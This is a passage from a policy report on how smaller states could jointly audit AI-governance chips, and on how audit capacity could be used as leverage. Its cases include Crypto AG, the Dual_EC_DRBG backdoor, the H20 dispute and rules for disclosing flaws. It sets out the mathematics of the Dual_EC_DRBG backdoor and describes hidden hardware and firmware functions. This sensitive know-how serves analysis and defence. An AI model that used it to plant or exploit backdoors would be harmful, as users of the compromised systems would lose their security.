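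A newer body, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), lets less powerful states help run its work. According to its *Phase I Summary Report*, the Netherlands and Britain led one working group, Australia and Poland another, and Sweden and the United States a third. A state that leads a group can put questions on the agenda even if other states have better laboratories.

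### Neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina both developed uranium enrichment while they were rivals, and neither accepted full international inspections. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The agency has a small permanent staff and a pool of roughly 100 inspectors, most of whom work for nuclear bodies in their own countries between missions.

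This arrangement uses inspectors' loyalty to their home governments, since an Argentine inspector has little reason to hide a Brazilian violation. It also works because the two countries have similar nuclear skills. They could still have colluded, but an agreement with the IAEA, also from 1991, lets its inspectors check both countries as well.

Malaysia and Singapore could count the chips in each other's data centres this way. But they would learn nothing about hidden functions, because neither country designed the accelerators.

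### Open competitions

In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers worldwide to propose a cipher to replace an ageing American standard. It accepted 15 designs from teams in about a dozen countries, and the teams and other researchers spent about two years looking for flaws in them. NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2003 the United States approved AES for its own top-secret information.

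NIST launched another competition in 2016 to find methods that could withstand future quantum computers. It received 82 submissions from 25 countries and published the first three standards in August 2024. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, broke SIKE, one of the later candidates, after it had survived nearly five years of public study. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. A small country can therefore contribute a lot to an open competition if it has a few excellent people. But SIKE also shows that a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years while many experts are looking for one.

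Competitions have not persuaded every government. China has its own cipher, SM4, and opened its own call for post-quantum methods in 2025. The agency that hosts a competition also makes the final choice, so a rival state might want to share in that decision.

Contestants attacking a secure enclosure need a supply of real ones to break, whereas anyone can copy a cipher for free. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret stored in its RP2350, a cheap chip with secure boot. By January 2025 four entrants had succeeded by different methods, all of which required physical access. The company published the weaknesses they found, which its own testing had missed.

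Aarne and Petrie would likewise let outside researchers attack randomly chosen flexHEG devices. This would cost much more, since 200 accelerators at $30,000 each come to $6 million. Organisers could save most of that by fitting the guarantee processor and enclosure to a dummy load that gives off as much heat as an accelerator.

Baker and colleagues suggest testing verification technology before states rely on it, through contests run by NIST and attacks by companies and intelligence agencies. The contests would have to compete with intelligence agencies, which might pay more than the prize for a flaw that nobody else knew about.

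### What the AI safety institutes have tested together

A network of government AI institutes already pools experts, but it works on AI models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set it up in November 2024. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

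The network held its first joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 (*International joint testing exercise*, Britain's AI Security Institute). The February test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part. One part tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud. Singapore ran the main tests and led the analysis. The other institutes contributed translations into eight languages, and people marked the agents' behaviour to check the verdicts of the AI models used as judges. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks,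 and France and South Korea ran their own variations. Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity, and only three members ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

None of the three exercises tested chips or firmware. The network's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only automated tests of AI models and excludes agents and attacks on a model's safeguards. At their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

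Baker and colleagues suggest pilot projects with AI safety institutes to develop verification technology. The institutes know how to divide a test among governments, but they would have to hire hardware specialists or borrow them from other agencies.

In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Singapore, Kenya and Norway, called for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement was about advanced models, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

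### Where pooling can fail

The third exercise shows how easily the strongest partner ends up doing most of the technical work. Singapore's approach was sensible because results are easier to compare when one team runs the main tests. But translators and markers may learn something about evaluation without becoming better able to run a test. A member of a shared chip laboratory that only sent samples and received reports would have the same problem. Britain and Norway avoided it by each building a prototype. Members of a laboratory could rotate jobs so that engineers from every state regularly prepare samples and run the microscope, although this would slow the work and spoil some chips.

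States with the most expertise to share usually also have the most secrets to protect. Russia has opposed letting states without nuclear weapons help verify disarmament because it fears that weapon secrets would spread. A country with advanced methods for attacking chips might join a pooled team but withhold the best of them. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Five states with little experience would have fewer secrets to protect but also less to learn from one another.

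Export controls can restrict tools and training. In September 2024 the United States added certain scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips to its control list. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export to that engineer's country, so a laboratory with staff from five states might need permission for several nationalities. Published information is generally exempt, which gives such a laboratory good reason to use open chip designs and published methods.

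Staff may also leave for better-paid jobs in industry. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A state with only one person who can prepare chip samples then has a 20% chance of losing that skill within a year. A shared laboratory with three such people has a 0.8% chance of losing all of them within a year, if their decisions are unrelated. The chance could be higher, since a new chip factory nearby might hire all three.

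Governments bring their own aims to joint work. NIST (2026), whose AI centre represents the United States in the network of institutes, promised that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" there. A joint chip laboratory could follow ABACC's principle and have engineers from other states test each member's samples. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that people who work together for a long time may mistake trust in another state for confidence in their own ability to detect cheating. A pooled team therefore needs repeatable results even if its members get on well.

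The states that supply the technology can also limit a team's access to it. In the autumn of 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The United States lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Britain has one of the most experienced institutes, but its AI minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." Published firmware is harder to withhold than a model, but a government could cut off the supply of chips for testing in the same way.

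### One laboratory for five states

Suppose Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam agree to audit an open guarantee processor made on a 40 nm process, which is old enough for the Bochum team's method. That method found every planted change in the team's 40 nm chip. Each state keeps five firmware specialists at home, and the shared laboratory employs 15 chip engineers and 20 people to prepare, attack and photograph chips.

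At $120,000 a year each, the 60 people would cost $36 million over five years. With $20 million for equipment, the total would be $56 million, or about $11 million per state. The smaller programme described earlier would cost a single state about $31 million. These figures are illustrative, and the savings depend on the five states agreeing where to put the laboratory and hiring people on merit.

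The firmware work suits a group well. All five teams could compile each release on their own computers and compare fingerprints, so a corrupted computer in one capital would stand out. They could split the slower job of reading the code into five parts and give each part to teams from two states. Every line would then have two readers with different employers, and each team would read only two-fifths of the code. This might let them keep up with an update every three months if the code stayed small.

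Sharing also makes sampling more effective. Suppose each state imports 20,000 of the processors and the laboratory photographs ten from each state every year, about one chip a week in total. If the factory had altered 1,000 of the 100,000 and spread them evenly, the laboratory would have about a 40% chance of picking an altered chip in a year. A state testing only its own ten would have about a 10% chance. If the factory had sent all 1,000 altered chips to the Philippines, the laboratory's chance would still be about 40%, because one in 20 Philippine chips would be altered. If only 100 chips were altered, its chance would be about 5%. These figures assume that the microscope would reveal the alteration.

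| Step | Could the five states do it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and read the firmware | Yes, for each release | Flaws that none of their readers would recognise |
| Review the circuit description | Yes, though slowly | Suppliers' unpublished components |
| Read the boot memory and compare chips with the layout | Yes, for a small sample | Changes that have no visible shape |
| Attack the processor | Partly | Methods that stronger states keep secret |
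| Attack the secure enclosure | Only simple attacks at first | Experience with large devices that need cooling |
| Watch the mature-node factory | Partly, with engineers from Malaysia's foundries | The factory's consent and enough staff for every shift |
| Audit the accelerator or watch its factory | No | The published design, leading-edge equipment and experienced staff |

The five states could pay a European smart-card laboratory to attack the enclosure, and could send their own engineers to work on the test. That would give the states experience as well as a report, if the laboratory and its export authorities agreed.

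Even if the guarantee processor passed every test, the accelerator beside it might still have a hidden off-switch. To look for one, the five states would need the manufacturer's help, or a partner that already had the knowledge and was free to share it.

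## Can the ability to audit be used as leverage over other states?

To find out whether their accelerators had a hidden off-switch, the five Southeast Asian states would need a partner with better laboratories, which could ask for something in return. A state with strong audit capacity could also keep quiet about a flaw it found, or falsely claim to have found one. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that any state had used an audit of AI governance hardware in these ways. The nearest case was China's suggestion in 2025 that NVIDIA's H20 chip might have a backdoor. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, where buyers also had to trust devices they could not check.

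### How an auditor could apply pressure

An auditor could make its help conditional on a favour. Suppose a country's data centres rent out 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, and the chips stop working without a current firmware update. If the government refuses to approve an update that nobody has audited, a month's delay would cost the data centres about $14.4 million in lost rent. A foreign power with the only suitable laboratory could ask for the country's vote at the United Nations before starting the audit. It could ask for much less if another laboratory would do the audit on time for $1 million.

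Companies can also make benefits conditional on verification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Southeast Asian cloud companies reportedly had to join NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence system to become official partners, even before NVIDIA widened the requirement on 30 November 2026. Partners get preferred access to NVIDIA's chips.

An auditor that found a flaw could keep it secret and use it to read data, forge a device's reports or prepare a shutdown. The state relying on the audit would receive a clean audit report and have no reason to hire anyone else. The auditor could spy for years without revealing the flaw, but threatening to switch off a data centre would reveal that the flaw exists, and the auditor might soon lose the ability to use it.

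A state can allege a flaw in a chip without having a laboratory, though people are more likely to believe a state known for good laboratories. The state can say that its evidence is secret, and the manufacturer cannot prove that a closed chip has no hidden functions.

A government can also write a standard that only its own side can test. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Its cipher was secret, and only a small group of Chinese companies had access to it, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with potential competitors. China shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections and published the cipher, now called SM4, in 2006.

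Finally, a state can cut off certificates or tools. If Washington ordered NVIDIA to stop serving one country, data centres there could no longer use NVIDIA's attestation service to prove that their chips ran genuine firmware. Similarly, in 2022 several Western companies stopped issuing Russian websites the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. Russia set up its own issuer, but most browsers did not accept its certificates. The American restrictions that delayed test equipment for Britain's Huawei centre, and the limits on the strongest AI auditing tools, can have the same effect even if nobody intends them as pressure.

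### Where weaponised interdependence fits

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few governments gain power from global networks. Businesses tend to join the networks that others already use, so payments and data end up flowing through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

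A state needs laws and agencies to turn its authority over a hub into leverage. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for making those companies cut other states off. In financial messaging, it could both collect information and cut states off, as long as its allies agreed.

Chip auditing shares some of these features. Laboratories get better with practice, and a certificate is more useful when many governments accept it, so the work could concentrate in a few places. An auditor with clients in 50 countries would learn about flaws in their devices before they did, which is a panopticon effect. The power to withdraw a certificate that everyone requires would be a chokepoint.

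Laboratories are easier to replace than payment networks. A payment network is useless with only one member, but a state can get a good result from an obscure laboratory. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure, so their theory applies better to shared certificates and attestation services than to laboratory work. It also does not explain false allegations well. A government that uses them to scare its own companies away from a foreign chip is relying on the size of its market, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate source of power.

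Farrell and Newman also disagree with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected the imbalances in global networks to shrink over time. They think established networks resist change, at least in the short to medium term. If they are right, the first group of laboratories a chip treaty relies on could be hard to displace, even if other states later build good ones. Tran makes the related point that when outsiders cannot see inside an AI model, authority passes to whoever controls the institutions that certify and audit it.

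### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using an internal CIA history and German records. American and German officials declined to comment but did not dispute the documents.

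A cipher machine combines each message with a stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. Crypto AG's owners had its engineers build machines whose streams followed patterns that American codebreakers could work out. Only a few friendly governments got secure machines.

Several customers came to suspect their machines, but few could find out whether they were right. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed that its machines had exposed its messages to Britain. A Crypto AG representative flew to Buenos Aires and said that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that the main machines were unbreakable. Argentina kept buying them. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the company's products, and several governments suspended their contracts. According to the CIA history, Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

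The company could not always keep the secret from its engineers. In 1977 it dismissed one who had visited Damascus to deal with complaints. He had apparently repaired the Syrian machines, since the NSA could suddenly no longer read Syria's traffic.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's encryption machines because they suspected the company had links with the West. The states with the most expertise so avoided the weakness in the machines, while the CIA kept reading other states' messages until well into this century. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018.

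*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The United States gained such an advantage through Crypto AG in 1978, when the NSA read Egypt's messages during the Camp David peace talks with Israel. Egypt did not know it was under pressure and could not resist it.

The Crypto AG case shows that suspicion is of little use to a state that cannot test its equipment. Argentina rightly suspected its machines and had reason to act, but the only technical answer it got came from the seller. Crypto AG's designs were closed, though, so the case does not show that a rigged device with an open design would go undetected for as long.

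### What is known about Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect American random-number standard, was open to everyone. NIST published it in 2006. The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret number $s$. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator calculates

$$s_{i+1} = x(s_i P), \qquad r_{i+1} = x(s_{i+1} Q),$$

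where $x$ means the first coordinate of a point. It keeps $s_{i+1}$ secret and outputs $r_{i+1}$ without its first 16 bits.

Suppose somebody knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. They can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives them a short list of candidates for the point $R = s_{i+1}Q$. Multiplying the right one by $d$ gives

$$dR = s_{i+1}dQ = s_{i+1}P,$$

and the first coordinate of this point is the generator's next secret number. They can check the guess against a little more output and then predict everything that follows, including encryption keys. Nobody can calculate $d$ from $P$ and $Q$, but whoever chose the two points could have started from $d$.

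| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows *d* can predict the output | Proven. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed it in 2007, and others later ran the attack with values they had chosen themselves |
| The NSA opposed choosing *Q* in a way that outsiders could check | Documented in an email between people working on the standard, which NIST later released |
| The NSA knows *d* for the published values | Suspected. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, but nobody has published *d* |
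| The NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default | Reuters reported it in 2013. RSA denied agreeing to weaken its products |
| Attackers replaced *Q* in firewalls made by Juniper | Proven. Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in 2015, and researchers found the changed value. Nobody has proved who did it |

Certification rules made the problem worse. The standard let developers generate their own points, but the developers of the widely used OpenSSL software learned that a product had to use the published ones to pass US certification. So a company that used this generator and wanted to sell to the US government could not choose safer values. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013 and later withdrew it.

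The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator is the best historical argument for publication. Outsiders found its weakness a year after the standard appeared, without a laboratory and without having to prove what the NSA knew. A small state with one good cryptographer could have refused the generator in 2007, though RSA kept it as a default until 2013.

### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to Fortune (2025).

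The regulator's statement, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gives two grounds for the summons. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and American AI experts had revealed that tracking and remote-shutdown technologies for NVIDIA's chips were mature. The statement did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20. The claim that the technology was mature has some support, since Representative Foster later said NVIDIA had told him it could meet tracking requirements. But that ability is not evidence that NVIDIA secretly added such functions to the H20.

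NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. A few days later, its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared mandatory kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that had a backdoor for the US government and that researchers found to be flawed. The post gave outside engineers no evidence they could check, and NVIDIA could not have proved its denial without opening the whole chip to inspection.

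Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm. It also came a week after an American government plan had recommended exploring location checks on chips, so the security worry had some basis. Beijing also had a commercial interest, since Chinese companies that avoided the H20 would probably buy more domestic chips. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

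The pressure worked quickly without any published evidence. A social media account linked to state television claimed that hardware backdoors could allow remote shutdown, and the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun Malaysia. By 12 August, 12 days after the summons, authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In a 2023 dispute with the American memory maker Micron, the regulator at least ran a formal review, which Micron failed after 51 days, but it did not publish the technical findings then either.

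In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China a stronger chip, the H200. NVIDIA had sold none there by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese authorities let in the first H200s that August, case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early December NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland. As far as the public record shows, the regulator had still published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

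The United States has made similar accusations against companies including Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI, according to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*. In February 2020, American officials said that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points meant for the police. They shared intelligence with some allies but did not publish it, and Huawei denied the claim. A country like Kenya or Brazil, choosing between an American chip and a Chinese one, could have heard that both contained backdoors without seeing proof of either claim.

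### Who learns about a flaw first?

The United States and China have both published rules for what happens when someone finds a previously unknown flaw in a computer product. These rules would also affect auditors of AI chips.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Vulnerabilities Equities Process, charter published in November 2017 | Regulations on flaws in network products, in force since September 2021 |
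| Whom they bind | Government agencies | Manufacturers, network operators, and people who find or publish flaws |
| Main duty | Agencies submit new flaws to a board, which weighs disclosure against intelligence use | Manufacturers report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days |
| Telling foreign parties | The process does not cover private researchers | Nobody may give an unpublished flaw to a foreign party other than the manufacturer |
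| Public record | A count of disclosed flaws but not of kept ones | Little about how agencies use the reports |

The American board includes the Commerce Department as well as the CIA and the Defense Department, so at least one member has a reason to argue for repairing flaws. The members vote when they disagree, and every year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. The government said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. Outsiders don't know how many it kept secret, so they cannot tell whether 39 is nearly all of them or very few.

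The charter came after a serious failure, in which the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a tool it had used for years to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 other hackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies.

China's rule gives officials early knowledge of software flaws. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that companies use worldwide, and told its developers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was helping Chinese state hackers find more unknown flaws. That is plausible, but Microsoft inferred it from a rise in attacks and did not trace particular flaws through the ministry.

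Under these rules, a state that relies on foreign auditors might not be told about the flaws they find. If Indonesia hired a Chinese laboratory to test an American guarantee processor and the laboratory found a flaw, China's 2021 regulations would apparently let the laboratory tell the American manufacturer but not Indonesia. A private American laboratory could tell Indonesia unless a contract or export rules prevented it. An American government laboratory would probably have to report the flaw to the board first.

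In the United States and China, evaluators work closely with intelligence services. The NSA runs the American Common Criteria scheme and acts as secretariat for the board that decides whether the government discloses security flaws. Western researchers identify CNITSEC, China's state evaluation centre, as part of the Ministry of State Security. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI are separate from their countries' intelligence services, which is a reason to prefer them as auditors, although their governments could still pressure them.

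### What limits an auditor's power

An audit is partly a public good, because once someone publishes a flaw, every owner of the device can benefit without further work by the finder. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to his test computer took about half a second too long. He found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux systems use, and reported it publicly. Developers around the world removed it within days. Part of the backdoor was in the released package but missing from the public source code, so finding it required comparing the two or examining the package itself.

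Rivals also have reasons to check each other. If the United States falsely alleged that a Chinese guarantee processor sent out secret data, Chinese engineers could publish the design and tests that contradicted the claim. If the device were open, laboratories in India or Germany could repeat those tests, and Washington would have less credibility the next time it made such a claim. The H20 was closed, so NVIDIA could only deny the allegations about it.

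For a state that cannot retest, some of these limits offer more protection than others. The state benefits from published flaws even if it understands little about them, as long as the manufacturer issues a repair and the state's engineers install it. It benefits from rivalry only when the flaw would also harm one of the rivals.

A state that cannot audit the hardware itself can resist false allegations more easily than any other abuse, provided it can pay a third party to retest. The allegation needs to be specific, for example that a certain message makes the device shut down. Even then, a retest could miss a hidden function that responds only to a message signed with a secret key. The XZ backdoor worked this way, but researchers could still show that it existed because they had the code.

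A state that relies on another state's audits is most exposed to a false report that a device has no problems, because such a report contains no specific claim for another laboratory to test. The relying state can order a second audit, but it would have to do so for every device because it wouldn't know which ones need it.

### Safeguards against abuse

A treaty could require anyone who alleges a flaw to publish the method and enough evidence for others to repeat the test, and let members ignore claims that fall short. Such a rule would have given NVIDIA a specific claim to answer in 2025. But intelligence agencies sometimes learn of a real flaw only through a source they cannot reveal. They could give their evidence to a small panel in confidence, though everyone else would then have to trust the panel.

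Letting any two of three auditors approve an update would make extortion harder, because no single auditor could block an update to extract a favour. An outvoted auditor would need the right to publish its objections.

After an allegation, the accused manufacturer should have the same right to a retest as the states that use the device. An appeal panel would exclude experts from both the accusing state and the manufacturer's home state. A common fund would have to pay for the test, or the right would be of little use to the poorest members. The panel would have to work quickly, since Chinese buyers received warnings about the H20 within 12 days. The devices could keep running in the meantime unless the accuser had shown an immediate danger.

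Disclosure deadlines have worked well in software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Hardware flaws take longer to fix. Researchers reported the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown to manufacturers in mid-2017, but the public did not learn of them until January 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. A chip treaty could avoid such favouritism by having auditors warn all members at once. Some members might attack others before a fix was ready, so the first warning would have to explain how to protect a device without revealing the flaw.

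An auditing body also needs money that no single member can withdraw. The United States paid about 22% of UNESCO's budget until 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine and American law required the payments to stop. A chip auditing body could cap each member's share of the budget and collect several years' fees in advance.

Deadlines apply only to reported flaws, and none of these safeguards can make an intelligence agency reveal one it has kept secret. A relying state can limit the damage by buying devices from rival suppliers, so that one hidden flaw does not affect all its data centres. It can also refuse devices that stop working when an approval does not arrive. If the country with 10,000 accelerators could keep using the old firmware for another three months, a month's delay would do it almost no harm, and it would have three months to find another auditor.
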